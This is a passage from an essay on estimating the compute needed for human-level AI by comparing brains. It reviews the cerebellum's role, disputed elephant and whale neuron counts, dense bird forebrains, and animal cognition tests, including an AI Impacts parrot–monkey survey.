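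The ratio of neurons in the human brain to neurons in the retina depends on whether the cerebellum is counted, because the retina has no equivalent part to offset it. On Moravec's count of 100 million retinal neurons, the brain has 860 times as many neurons as the retina with the cerebellum and 170 times as many without it.

### People born without a cerebellum

The popular argument for leaving the cerebellum out is that people can live without one. In *Correcting a misconception*, a forum post about consciousness, a medical student suggests that the cerebellum's neurons could plausibly be approximated as a filter for noisy signals going to the limbs, and that a person without them can be perfectly conscious. Even if that is right, compute forecasts are about matching human abilities, which requires much more than being conscious.

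Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, call it a "neuromyth" that people born without the cerebellar hemispheres have intact movement and thought. Published case reports do claim this, but in every well-studied case they found evidence of both motor problems, such as late walking and slurred speech, and cognitive problems, including delayed language, descriptions of low intelligence and poor results at school. Fiez and Stoodley wrote to correct what they see as neglect of the cerebellum, so they are not neutral, and "descriptions of low intelligence" is rather weak evidence.

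There is little better evidence. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria* (2022), a case study, notes that high mortality has left few data from living patients with cerebellar agenesis, and that those data are inconsistent. Most people with the diagnosis also have some remaining cerebellar tissue. Researchers still dispute how much the condition affects a person's functioning.

Some children with an underdeveloped cerebellum do well on cognitive tests. *Loss of Neuron Navigator 2 Impairs Brain and Cerebellar Development* describes a girl with a markedly small and malformed cerebellum and several other brain abnormalities. She had significant motor delays but scored in the normal range on a Wechsler test, a standard intelligence scale. Her case does not show that a brain could manage without a cerebellum, because she had much of hers.

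These cases also bear on two separate claims. The first is that the cerebellum contributes nothing to thought. A single impaired patient is only weak evidence against this, because whatever disrupted the cerebellum may have disrupted other regions too. The second, which is the one a forecaster needs, is that 17 billion neurons are enough for human-level thought, even in a brain that would normally have 86 billion. A single person with no cerebellum and fully normal abilities would be strong evidence for it, but on Fiez and Stoodley's reading of the literature, nobody has found such a person.

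### What the cerebellum contributes to thought

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence that the cerebellum does more than control movement. Fiez and Stoodley point out that parts of it are regularly active during cognitive tasks, often about as strongly as the cortex. Its older regions deal with balance, eye movements and other motor control, while the newer lateral hemispheres connect to the cortical networks for thought and emotion. When people predict the meaning of upcoming words in language tasks, one region on the right side of the cerebellum is often active together with a left frontal region of the cortex. A forecaster who wanted to exclude only the neurons that control movement would therefore have to keep part of the cerebellum, and could not subtract the full 80% of the brain's neurons.

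Activity alone does not show that a region is needed, and the evidence from damage is mixed, especially in adults, as Fiez and Stoodley concede. Cerebellar damage does not cause aphasia, the loss of language that can follow a cortical stroke. Patients can still speak and understand, but their speech and sentence processing lose some coordination and timing, much as their movements do. Many score within normal limits on standard tests. Fiez and Stoodley suggest that these patients compensate with spare capacity and other parts of the brain, and that the tests, designed with the cortex in mind, miss what they have lost.

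That explanation is convenient, but a fair comparison supports it. Children who lose the left hemisphere early in life can keep remarkably good language, and few neuroscientists infer from this that the left hemisphere normally plays no part in language.

Damage to the cerebellum seems to do more harm early in life. Children who have had cerebellar tumours, or cerebellar injuries associated with premature birth, often have lasting cognitive and motor impairments. This fits Fiez and Stoodley's proposal that the cerebellum is especially important for learning. Researchers think that, for movement, the cerebellum builds internal models that predict the result of a command, and corrects the models when their predictions are wrong. If it does the same for thought, it could help people learn from few examples. Fiez and Stoodley contrast this with large language models, which train on more words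 than a person encounters in a lifetime.

The proposal is speculative, but if correct, it would complicate the case for leaving out the cerebellum. An adult brain might work tolerably well with only the 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum, yet have needed the 69 billion inside it to learn efficiently. A forecaster who left out the cerebellum would then estimate less compute for running a system, but might have to allow for more training.

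## Elephants and whales: larger brains than ours

Elephants and several species of whale have larger brains than people, but hardly anyone thinks they are cleverer, at least at the work AI forecasts are about, such as science and engineering. This suggests that brain mass does not determine intelligence, and it makes these animals a useful check on any measure a forecaster might scale by.

A measure that fails the check could still be a fair guide to computation, because an elephant's brain may do more computation than ours to control a huge body and a trunk. In that case, a forecaster could not assume that the same amount of computation always produces the same abilities.

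### The elephant count

For *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved the brain of one adult male African elephant and counted the nuclei, as they had done with human brains. The elephant's brain weighed 4,619 g and had 257 billion neurons, both about three times the human figures. The cerebellum held 251 billion of those neurons, or 97.5%. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third of the human number.

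A forecaster who knew the computing power of an elephant's brain would divide it by three to estimate the human figure if scaling by mass or total neurons, but multiply it by three if scaling by cortical neurons. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine. Between most mammals, scaling by total neurons and by cortical neurons gives similar results, because most have about four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. The elephant has 45. The team suggested that the extra neurons might process signals from the trunk or elephants' very low-pitched calls.

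The elephant's cortical grey matter has about 3,700 neurons per milligram, compared with 21,000 in humans, and the team infers that each neuron, including its branches, is much larger. This is a difficult case for Moravec's argument that large neurons do proportionately more work, because scaling by volume would make the elephant's cortex about twice as powerful as ours.

One elephant may not be typical. In a later study of mice, the group found that individuals varied by about 50% around the average. Even if the elephant counts were off by that much in either direction, the elephant would still have more neurons than a human in the whole brain and fewer in the cortex. *Evolution of Cognitive Brains* (Roth and Dicke, 2017) gives a higher figure of 11 billion for the elephant cortex, calculated from older measurements of neuron density, but that is also below its human figure of 15 billion.

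### Whale counts that differ tenfold

The whale counts are much less settled. *Total neocortical cell number in the mysticete brain* (Eriksen and Pakkenberg, 2007) estimated that a minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons in its neocortex, using stereology, which samples tissue under a microscope. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues, 2014) applied the same method to ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. The whales averaged 37.2 billion, nearly twice the human figure from stereology, and ranged from 29 to 46 billion. The paper concluded that cortical neuron counts are of limited value for comparing cognition across distantly related animals.

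Herculano-Houzel's group concluded instead that the whale counts were wrong. Whales descend from hoofed mammals, which have sparsely packed cortices, so the group predicted that even a pilot whale would have only about 3 billion cortical neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues tested the prediction by dissolving the right half of one minke whale's brain, counting its neurons and doubling the result (*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, 2025). They found 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex, a quarter of the earlier estimate, and 57.5 billion in the whole brain. For a brain of 3,600 g, the average mass of the ten that Mortensen and colleagues studied, their equation for whales and hoofed mammals gives about 3.5 billion cortical neurons, less than a tenth of the number Mortensen and colleagues reported.

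The two methods can go wrong in different ways. Stereology counts neurons in a small sample and scales up. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per brain, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the high estimates to this sparse sampling. They note that Eriksen and Pakkenberg counted at most 215 neurons per brain, from 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000. In the whale cortex that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues dissolved, neuron density varied almost fourfold between pieces, so a small sample could easily include too many dense or sparse areas.

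The small samples are a good reason to distrust the precision of the estimates, but they do not explain why the estimates are so high. Small random samples give noisy results, too high for some animals and too low for others. If the neurons were scattered independently, counting 200 of them would give an error of about 7%, and uneven packing would add to that. But the estimates for all ten pilot whales were 29 billion neurons or more. A tenfold overestimate would require a consistent error, such as regularly sampling dense tissue or mistaking other cells for neurons.

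Dissolving the tissue may produce counts that are too low. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* warns that grinding can damage nuclei, and that the method depends entirely on how well the stains distinguish each cell type. *Total Number Is Important*, a 2018 defence of stereology, adds that researchers must cut out the region accurately before dissolving it.

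Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reply that their count of 133 billion non-neuronal cells in the cortex fits the earlier stereological estimate of 98 billion glia, once blood-vessel cells are allowed for. This makes it unlikely that grinding destroyed most of the nuclei, but it is weaker evidence that the stain worked. If the antibody had missed three-quarters of the whale's neurons, those 10 billion neurons would have been included in the 133 billion and would have been hard to notice.

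Miller, Balaram and colleagues (2014), in *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number in chimpanzee primary visual cortex*, got similar results from both methods in one chimpanzee, but this doesn't guarantee that the methods would agree in whale tissue.

Layer-by-layer measurements make the low whale counts harder to accept. Ridgway and colleagues (2019), in *Higher neuron densities in the cerebral cortex and larger cerebellums may limit dive times*, examined two areas of cortex in a bottlenose dolphin. They found more than 10,000 neurons per cubic millimetre (roughly a milligram) in every layer but the outermost, which averaged about 3,300. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues correctly object that Ridgway's overall averages give this sparse layer too little weight, since it is thick in whales and dolphins. But even the sparse layer is denser than the minke whale's grey matter, which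 has 2,400 neurons per milligram, so no reweighting could bring the dolphin's average that low. Some of the gap may be due to the dolphin's smaller brain, since smaller brains tend to be denser.

The lower counts still seem more likely. They fit the pattern across several dozen mammals, including the whales' hoofed relatives, whereas the higher counts would make whales extreme exceptions. But the pattern comes from the same counting method as the lower counts, and their direct evidence from whales comes from half of one brain. Herculano-Houzel also has a stake in the result because she has long argued that cortical neuron numbers predict cognitive ability, and a pilot whale with 37 billion cortical neurons would contradict that.

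### How the measures rank four animals

In this table, the number in brackets is the animal's rank on that measure.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Cortical neurons, dissolved tissue | Cortical neurons, microscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 g (1) | 257 billion (1) | 5.6 billion (3) | 11 billion (3) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,600 g (2) | 40 to 60 billion, predicted (3) | 3.5 billion, predicted (4) | 37 billion (1) |
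| Human | 1,500 g (3) | 86 billion (2) | 16 billion (1) | 19 to 23 billion (2) |
| Chimpanzee | 450 g (4) | 28 billion, predicted (4) | 6 to 7 billion (2) | 6 billion (4) |

The predicted figures come from putting brain mass into the equations that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues fitted to related animals. The pilot whale's total would be higher if its cortex really had 37 billion neurons. Roth and Dicke calculated the microscope figures for the elephant and the chimpanzee from neuron density.

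Elephants and pilot whales have heavier brains than humans, and elephants also have more neurons in total. Humans have the most cortical neurons only in counts made from dissolved tissue. Humans also rank first by encephalization quotient, but the pilot whale's is 2.4, about the same as a chimpanzee's, and the elephant's is little more than half that.

For compute estimates, the choice of starting animal matters as much as the choice of measure. Scaling from a chimpanzee to a human multiplies the compute by about 2.3 to 3.7, depending on the column used. Scaling from a pilot whale by cortical neurons gives a human brain either a little over half or nearly five times the whale's compute, depending on the counting method. A forecaster scaling up from an animal brain would do much better to start with another primate.

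### Packing density and conduction speed

Cortical neuron counts do not fully match judgments of animal intelligence. Roth and Dicke judge elephants and whales to be less intelligent than great apes with similar numbers of cortical neurons. They also think capuchin monkeys, with about a billion, come close to the apes in some respects. In *Neuronal factors determining high intelligence* (2016), which Thompson (2016) quotes at length, Dicke and Roth proposed a broader measure called information processing capacity. It combines the number of cortical neurons with how densely they are packed, how far apart they are and how fast their fibres conduct signals.

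In theory, a cortex can do more if its neurons exchange signals quickly. The time a signal takes depends on its distance, its speed and the delay at the synapse, which Roth and Dicke treat as roughly constant among mammals. Signals have further to travel between neurons in a sparse cortex, and they move more slowly along fibres with thin myelin, a fatty insulation. According to Roth and Dicke, elephants and whales have both disadvantages, while monkeys and apes have dense cortices and thick myelin.

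The distance between neurons adds less than it may seem to, because it follows directly from packing density and changes only with the cube root of that density. The elephant's grey matter has about a sixth of the human neuron density, so neighbouring neurons are about 1.8 times as far apart. Slower fibres would add to the delay, but Roth and Dicke do not calculate by how much.

Sparse packing cannot explain away the high pilot whale count. Mortensen and colleagues' figures give about 31,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. They describe this as lower than in humans, but it is slightly above the 25,000 to 30,000 that Roth and Dicke give for humans and gorillas. The same measurement produced both the count and the density, so a forecaster cannot accept one and reject the other. If the count is right, the explanation must rest almost entirely on slow fibres.

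The proposal is biologically plausible, but Roth and Dicke give no formula or calculated capacities, so it is hard to tell whether it predicts anything. Small rodents have densely packed neurons and short distances between them, so their limited intelligence is explained by having too few neurons. Slow signals are the explanation for elephants, which have plenty of neurons. Either explanation may be true, but if elephants had outperformed chimpanzees on tests, a supporter could have said that the extra neurons made up for the delay. The measure therefore looks largely fitted to the exceptions. A proper test would set the weight of each factor using rodents, carnivores and monkeys, then predict how elephants and whales perform.

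A theorist could add other differences between neurons in the same way. McMurray (2021) reports on the website BrainFacts that the main type of neuron in the elephant's cortex has the same total length of dendrites (the branches that receive signals) as its primate equivalent, which suggests that it can handle as much information. In minke whales, the branches are shorter than in giraffes. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues also note that the whale's cortical neurons contain a protein associated with producing heat, and speculate that keeping the brain warm in cold water leaves less energy for signalling.

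### How little testing there is

Judgements about elephant intelligence rest on a handful of experiments with captive animals, mostly Asian elephants. According to Roth and Dicke's review, elephants learned only gradually to pull a string to get food, and most could not apply the skill to similar tasks. In several experiments they failed to learn to reach food with a stick. One of three elephants passed the mirror test, which checks whether an animal recognises its own reflection, but that elephant soon lost interest. Elephants see poorly, so a visual test may be unfair to them. Their most impressive ability seems to be long-term memory for places and companions, which a short puzzle is unlikely to reveal.

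There is even less evidence for whales. Mortensen and colleagues acknowledge that the cognitive abilities of pilot whales are unknown. Most of the evidence comes from captive bottlenose dolphins, and some of it is fairly good. Roth and Dicke consider dolphins better at imitation than any other non-human mammal. In tests that let an animal decline a question when it is unsure, dolphins declined at the same points where people had trouble, while capuchins failed such tests. Dolphins therefore do not obviously belong below capuchins in cognitive ability.

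Neuron counts and test results also mostly come from different species. The elephant count comes from an African elephant, and the disputed whale counts come from minke and pilot whales. A mismatch between neurons and intelligence could come from the measure, the tests, or the assumption that one species can stand in for another. Brain mass and total neuron count still fail as rankings of intelligence, because no plausible result would put elephants above humans at science or engineering, but the order of elephants, dolphins and apes remains open.

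*Indices of comparative cognition* comes closer to a common test by comparing species on reversal learning, in which an animal learns which of two options brings a reward and then has to switch when the experimenter swaps them. The number of cortical neurons accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 42% for the encephalization quotient and 30% for brain volume. But the comparison included no elephants or whales, the animals for which brain size and cortical neuron count diverge most. The largest brains in it belonged to humans, followed by horses and gorillas.

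## Crows and parrots: small brains with dense forebrains

Crows and parrots pose the opposite puzzle to elephants, because they have tiny brains but do well on tests of intelligence. New Caledonian crows use tools and can plan a series of steps while keeping track of tools out of sight. Ravens will pass up a small treat for a token they can trade for a bigger treat the next day. In *Why birds are smart*, Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose rank these birds with great apes, although a crow's or parrot's brain weighs at most 25 g and a chimpanzee's about 400 g.

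If that ranking is right, a forecaster who scales by brain mass greatly underestimates a raven's computing power relative to a chimpanzee's. Counting neurons instead removes much but not all of the discrepancy.

### Neurons in 28 species of bird

Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, 2016) dissolved the brains of 28 species, from the zebra finch to the emu, and counted the nuclei region by region. Herculano-Houzel, one of the senior authors, had already used this method on human brains. The method takes about a day for a whole bird brain, according to Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates*.

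Parrots and songbirds (the group that includes crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of a walnut in its shell and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain (Vanderbilt University, *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*, 2016).

*Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (Güntürkün, Ströckens and colleagues, 2017) gives pallial counts of 1.2 billion neurons for the raven and 1.28 billion for the kea, a New Zealand parrot. It also reports that a rook has 11 times as many pallial neurons as a pigeon, a raven 17 times as many and a blue macaw 27 times as many. Given the raven's 1.2 billion, these ratios imply about 70 million for the pigeon, 0.8 billion for the rook and 1.9 billion for the macaw.

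| Animal | Brain mass | Pallial or cortical neurons | Those neurons per gram of brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,500 g | 16 billion | 11 million |
| Chimpanzee | about 400 g | 7.4 billion | 19 million |
| Macaw | 20.7 g | 1.9 billion | 92 million |
| Raven | about 15 g | 1.2 billion | 80 million |
| Rook | 8 to 10 g | 0.8 billion | about 90 million |
| Marmoset | about the same as the rook | under 0.3 billion | about 30 million or less |

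The rook and the marmoset, a small monkey, make the clearest comparison because their brains are about the same size. The rook has more than three times as many neurons in its pallium as the marmoset has in its cortex.

Neuron density also varies a great deal among birds. In *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022) compared three species of crow with pigeons, chickens and ostriches, using four birds of each. The ostrich has the largest brain of any bird but isn't known for being clever. Its pallium weighs 7.5 g on each side, compared with about 2 g in the crows, yet it has only 200 million neurons per side, while the crows have over 300 million. Scaling by pallial mass would therefore rate the ostrich at nearly four times a crow, while scaling by pallial neurons would rate it at about two-thirds.

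### Small neurons and a large pallial share

In most mammals, neurons get bigger as the brain does. Neuroanatomists used to assume this was unavoidable, because neurons in a large brain have to connect over longer distances. Herculano-Houzel thinks birds avoid this because most of their neurons stay small and connect locally, and only a few grow large enough to make the long connections.

Flight is the obvious reason for birds to have small, densely packed neurons, since a flying animal needs energy to carry every extra gram. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* suggests that pressure to save weight forced the neurons to shrink. Herculano-Houzel leaves open the possibility that small neurons are ancestral and that it was mammals' neurons that changed.

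*Bird brains*, a commentary on the counts, suggests that close packing also helps neurons communicate and could make processing faster. Birds have high body temperatures, at 40 to 42°C, and warmth speeds up signal conduction. Both points fit Roth and Dicke's idea that distance and conduction speed matter as well as the number of neurons.

Crows and parrots also have an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium. Güntürkün and colleagues put the share at 55% in parrots and 61% in songbirds, but *Why birds are smart* gives 62% and 78%. In primates, about 19% of neurons are in the cortex.

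The 78% figure is almost certainly too high. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* uses Olkowicz and colleagues' data and reports 1.6 pallial neurons per cerebellar neuron in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals. At those ratios, the pallium can hold at most 62% of the average parrot's neurons and about half of the average songbird's, even if there were no neurons outside the pallium and cerebellum. The share rises with brain size, so crows could well be above the songbird average. The macaw's pallium holds about 61% of the 3.1 billion neurons in its brain.

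Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, surveyed brain neuron counts in 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. They found only four major increases in the number of neurons for a given body size in over 300 million years. These came with the first birds, the first mammals, primates, and the group of land birds that includes crows, parrots, hawks and owls. A 90 kg Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, half as many as a goldcrest, a songbird weighing less than 5 g.

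### Clusters in place of layers

Most of the mammalian cortex is a sheet with six layers, whereas the bird pallium looks like a collection of clusters. A century ago the neurobiologist Ludwig Edinger took this as a sign that birds were less intelligent. He thought their forebrains had grown out of the striatum, a region associated with instinct and simple movement, and named the parts accordingly. Those names were still in use in 2005, when an international group of researchers campaigned to replace them.

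Anatomists have since found that birds have layers in some places. *Why birds are smart* describes studies that used polarised light and tracers to map the fibres. The sensory areas, which make up more than half of the pallium by volume, have layers and columns with repeating circuits much like those in cortex. But in birds, the layer that receives incoming signals also gets heavy feedback from other layers, while in mammals it gets little. Much of the output from the bird's sensory areas also passes through a separate cluster instead of leaving directly from the deepest layers.

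In birds, the areas that combine information from different senses and guide decisions have no layers. One of them, the nidopallium caudolaterale, functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, and some of its neurons stay active while a bird holds something in memory. Güntürkün and colleagues conclude that layers may be ideal for processing sensory information but that complex cognition is possible without them.

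The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 324 million years ago, and much of the similarity between their forebrains seems to have evolved separately. The layered cortex of mammals grows from the upper part of the embryonic pallium. Many of the layered sensory areas in birds grow from the side and lower parts, so they cannot be the same structure inherited from that ancestor. The evidence from gene activity is mixed. In two clusters of neurons that songbirds use for singing, the genes that control development resemble those in the lower part of the mammalian pallium, but the genes more closely tied to what the cells do resemble those in cortex. The *NSF Workshop Report* of March 2025 also describes bird and mammal forebrains as independently evolved structures with very similar circuit concepts.

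Shared ancestry gives little reason to expect a pallial neuron and a cortical neuron to be equal units of computation. Anyone who treats them as equal has to argue from the similarity of the circuits or from what the animals can do.

### The transparent cylinder

MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species and found that absolute brain volume best predicted their performance. Of the species, 23 were primates and only seven were birds. In the main task, an animal first learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by going to either end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must again go to an end instead of reaching straight for the food and bumping into the wall. Each animal gets ten trials.

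*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) reports results from the same test for five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws. This table compares their scores with some of MacLean and colleagues' results.

| Animal | Brain volume | Correct trials |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368 cm³ | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 cm³ | 100% |
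| Jackdaw | 5.2 cm³ | 97% |
| Bonobo | 341 cm³ | 95% |
| Coyote | 85 cm³ | 95% |
| Gorilla | 490 cm³ | 94% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 cm³ | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 cm³ | 80% |

The scores are a serious problem for brain volume as a predictor across birds and mammals, although volume still predicted performance among the ten bird species tested. When Herculano-Houzel reanalysed both studies, success rates roughly followed the number of pallial neurons, which fits the idea that performance depends on that number.

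But the test is too easy to separate the best performers. Ravens and chimpanzees both got everything right, so their scores cannot show whether one is better than the other. Coyotes and bonobos also scored about the same, though few people would consider them equally capable. Experience also affects the scores. Four of the seven bird species that MacLean and colleagues tested improved over the ten trials, which suggests that they were still learning about transparent surfaces. The crows in the 2016 test had known such surfaces since they were young.

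The prediction about neurons then failed with parrots. Kabadayi, Krasheninnikova and colleagues (2017), in *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor*, expected parrots to match crows and apes, because parrots have similarly dense forebrains and their brains are at least as large as those of crows. The 38 birds they tested, from three species of macaw and the African grey parrot, averaged 45% correct. The best species, the great green macaw, scored 59%. Some errors looked more like curiosity than a failure of restraint, because the bird touched the tube well away from the food. Counting those trials as correct raised the average only to 57%.

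Other results suggest that the cylinder task is a weak measure of brainpower in general. *Cats Parallel Great Apes and Corvids in Motor Self-Regulation* found that cats do as well as apes and crows, and that the size of the apparatus affects performance. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* reports a strong performance by a small songbird. In *The comparative science of "self-control"*, the psychologist Michael Beran objected that MacLean and colleagues had tested only one form of self-control. Holding back a movement is much less demanding than turning down a small reward now for a larger one later.

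Birds did worse on MacLean and colleagues' other task. The experimenter hides food under the same cup several times, then moves it to another cup in full view, and the animal has to avoid going back to the old one. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed the scores and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance. But this is weak evidence against birds, because each animal had a single trial, only four bird species took part, and New Caledonian crows do significantly better after training in following a person's hands.

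### A test battery for ravens

A wider range of tests gives a better comparison. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020), in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, adapted a battery that other researchers had designed to compare children with apes. Eight hand-raised ravens took nine physical tasks and six social tasks at four, eight, twelve and sixteen months of age. In one spatial task, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups on a tray and then rotated the tray. In a quantity task, the bird chose between two piles of food, such as three pieces and four. In a causal task, the bird had to pull a cloth with food on it rather than one with food beside it. The social tasks included following a person's gaze.

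The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans at handling quantities and reading a person's intentions. They did slightly worse on causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse on spatial tasks. Their scores hardly changed with age, so even at four months they matched adult apes on many of the tests.

The ravens came from four pairs of siblings, and the people who tested them had also raised them. A bigger problem for neuron counts is that animals with very different counts can get similar scores on the battery. Macaques have at most about a quarter as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, yet they had earlier scored about as well as apes on most of the tasks. Parrots of the same four species that did badly on the cylinder task performed at chance level on a similar battery. Pika and colleagues suspect that upbringing and handling partly explain this, because the people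 who tested the parrots had not raised them.

Observing birds in the wild avoids the problem of handling. Güntürkün and colleagues cite a comparison of 111 bird species in which the number of pallial neurons was the best predictor of complex cognition, as measured by innovation in more than 4,400 published reports of birds trying new foods or feeding techniques. The link held after allowing for how closely the species were related. Innovation fell as neuron density rose, because the smallest brains tend to be the densest. The total number of neurons therefore seems to matter more than their density.

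This is the strongest support for using pallial neuron counts to compare intelligence among birds, and it does not depend on a few famous species. But finding new ways to feed is only one kind of intelligence, and the comparison included no mammals, so it cannot show how many cortical neurons a pallial neuron is equivalent to.

### Pigeons and the choice of species

Researchers usually compare apes with crows and parrots, which are already known for cleverness. Sometimes the evidence comes from only one or two birds. For example, two of five magpies passed the mirror test, as did a single Clark's nutcracker. If researchers test only species known for cleverness, a high neuron count will seem to go with high ability whether or not that ability requires it.

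Pigeons are a useful check because they have so few pallial neurons, about a hundredth as many as a chimpanzee has in its cortex. Güntürkün and colleagues compared them with crows and primates on five abilities. Pigeons matched monkeys on three of them:

- remembering an array of coloured squares for a short time
- putting unfamiliar numbers of items in order
- telling written English words from nonsense strings, including words they had never seen

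Pigeons failed to recognise themselves in a mirror, and their close relatives, ring doves, could not follow a hidden object through a series of moves.

The pigeons needed far more training, though, and had trouble applying what they had learned to new material. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that extra neurons mainly make learning faster and more flexible. This is plausible, and it means that testing whether an animal can eventually do something may miss most of the benefit of the extra neurons.

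Equal scores are therefore poor evidence of equal computation. A chimpanzee has about six times as many cortical neurons as a raven has pallial neurons. If their similar test results meant that their brains did the same amount of computation, each raven neuron would have to do about six times as much as each chimpanzee neuron. A human has 2.2 times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, so if human and chimpanzee neurons did equal computation, a human brain would do only 2.2 times as much as a raven's.

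Güntürkün and colleagues try to narrow the gap by arguing that flexible thinking depends especially on associative neurons, which lie between the sensory and motor systems. Crows have about as many of these neurons as chimpanzees have in the prefrontal cortex. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because chimpanzees also have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex. The idea has better support among birds, where Ströckens and colleagues found twice as many associative neurons in crows as in ostriches.

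### The energy a bird neuron uses

Kaya von Eugen and colleagues found in 2022 that pigeon neurons use about a third as much energy as mammalian ones, as reported in *Why birds are smart*. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compared six mammal species and found that glucose use per neuron within each brain structure varied little between them.

Neurons use much of their energy for signalling, so the pigeon result could mean that a bird neuron does less. A small neuron may also have fewer synapses. But the result could equally mean that bird neurons do the same work with less energy, because they are small and each spike needs less at a high body temperature. We can't tell which explanation is right from energy use alone, and the answer could change the value of a bird neuron by a factor of three.

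### From a macaw to a human

Suppose an AI system matched a macaw and ran on 10^12 FLOP/s, an invented figure. The estimate of the compute needed to match a human would then depend on the human-to-macaw ratio used to scale that figure, such as the ratio of their neuron counts or brain masses.

| Measure | Macaw | Human | Macaws per human | Compute to match a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 20.7 g | 1,500 g | 72 | 7×10^13 FLOP/s |
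| Neurons in the whole brain | 3.1 billion | 86 billion | 28 | 3×10^13 FLOP/s |
| Pallial or cortical neurons | 1.9 billion | 16 billion | 8 to 9 | 9×10^12 FLOP/s |
| Energy use, if macaw neurons are like pigeon neurons | 0.24 watts | 20 watts | 83 | 8×10^13 FLOP/s |

Scaling from a macaw to a human by brain mass gives more than eight times as much compute as scaling by pallial neurons. The macaw has 2.6 times as many neurons per gram as a human, so the scaling factor drops from 72 by mass to 28 by total neurons. The macaw also has about three times as large a share of its neurons in the pallium, which accounts for the rest of the difference.

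The pallial figure seems the most relevant if the AI only has to think, since it leaves out the cerebellum. But it depends on a macaw's pallial neuron doing as much computation as a human cortical neuron. If it did only a third as much, in line with its energy use, one human would equal about 26 macaws, close to the figure for total neurons.

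## Parrots and monkeys with equal neuron counts: a survey made for AI forecasting

Scaling from a macaw to a human by neuron count assumes that a bird neuron contributes about as much to intelligence as a primate neuron. In February 2019 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, published a rare attempt to test this. Tegan McCaslin picked two monkeys and two parrots with matching neuron counts and had about 80 people judge how clever the animals' behaviour in the wild sounded.

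Comparing parrots and monkeys with equal neuron counts matters to forecasters because bird and primate forebrains evolved largely separately and have different layouts. If monkeys did much better with the same number of neurons, good designs would seem hard to find, and an AI developer with plenty of computing power could still lack one. If both did equally well, at least two designs would work, and the amount of hardware might matter more than its arrangement.

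Studying a second lineage also helps with a selection effect. Any species that wonders how intelligence evolved must belong to a lineage where it did, however unlikely that was, so the success of primates is weak evidence about the odds. Birds are better evidence, because humans could ask this question whether or not parrots were clever. But McCaslin (2019), in *Primates vs birds*, a blog post about the study, warns that equal performance would not show that brains are easy to get right, because evolution might have found two solutions by luck.

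### Choosing the animals

Researchers had counted the neurons of only five primate species whose totals fell within the range for birds, and there were few reports of how three of those species behave in the wild. That left the squirrel monkey and the owl monkey. The blue-and-yellow macaw was the only bird with about as many neurons as the squirrel monkey. The rook and the grey parrot both matched the owl monkey, and McCaslin chose the grey parrot because it is about as closely related to the macaw as the two monkeys are to each other.

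| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Brain mass, counted animals | Brain mass, other animals of the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel monkey | 3.2 billion | 30.2 g | 24.0 g (216 animals) |
| Macaw | 3.1 billion | 20.7 g | 17.0 g (20 animals) |
| Owl monkey | 1.5 billion | 15.7 g | 17.2 g (288 animals) |
| Grey parrot | 1.6 billion | 8.8 g | 6.4 g (1 animal) |

The neuron counts come from one macaw and two animals of each other species. The macaw and both squirrel monkeys had unusually large brains for their species. At the same neuron density, a typical member of either species would have about 2.5 billion neurons, so their counts would still match.

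The larger-brained pair has about twice as many neurons as the smaller-brained pair. AI Impacts had earlier analyzed laboratory tests on primates and found that a twofold gap was about the smallest that reliably showed up as a difference in intelligence.

To get enough material, McCaslin pooled reports on every species in each animal's genus. Average brain mass in the macaw genus ranges from 12 g in the red-fronted macaw to 25 g in the hyacinth macaw. Some of the reported macaw behaviour may therefore come from birds with smaller brains than an owl monkey's.

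### Summaries and raters

McCaslin searched English-language journals for reports of behaviour that suggested learning, flexibility or problem-solving. The search excluded anything that involved training or contact with people, including the well-known experiments with Alex, a grey parrot. Squirrel monkeys had the best coverage, while much of the grey parrot material came from two works by one author.

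McCaslin then wrote a short anonymous summary of each animal's behaviour in each category, removing clues where possible to whether it was a bird or a monkey. Raters scored the "cognitive complexity" of the behaviour relative to that of the other animals in the same category. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how much evidence each category gave about intelligence.

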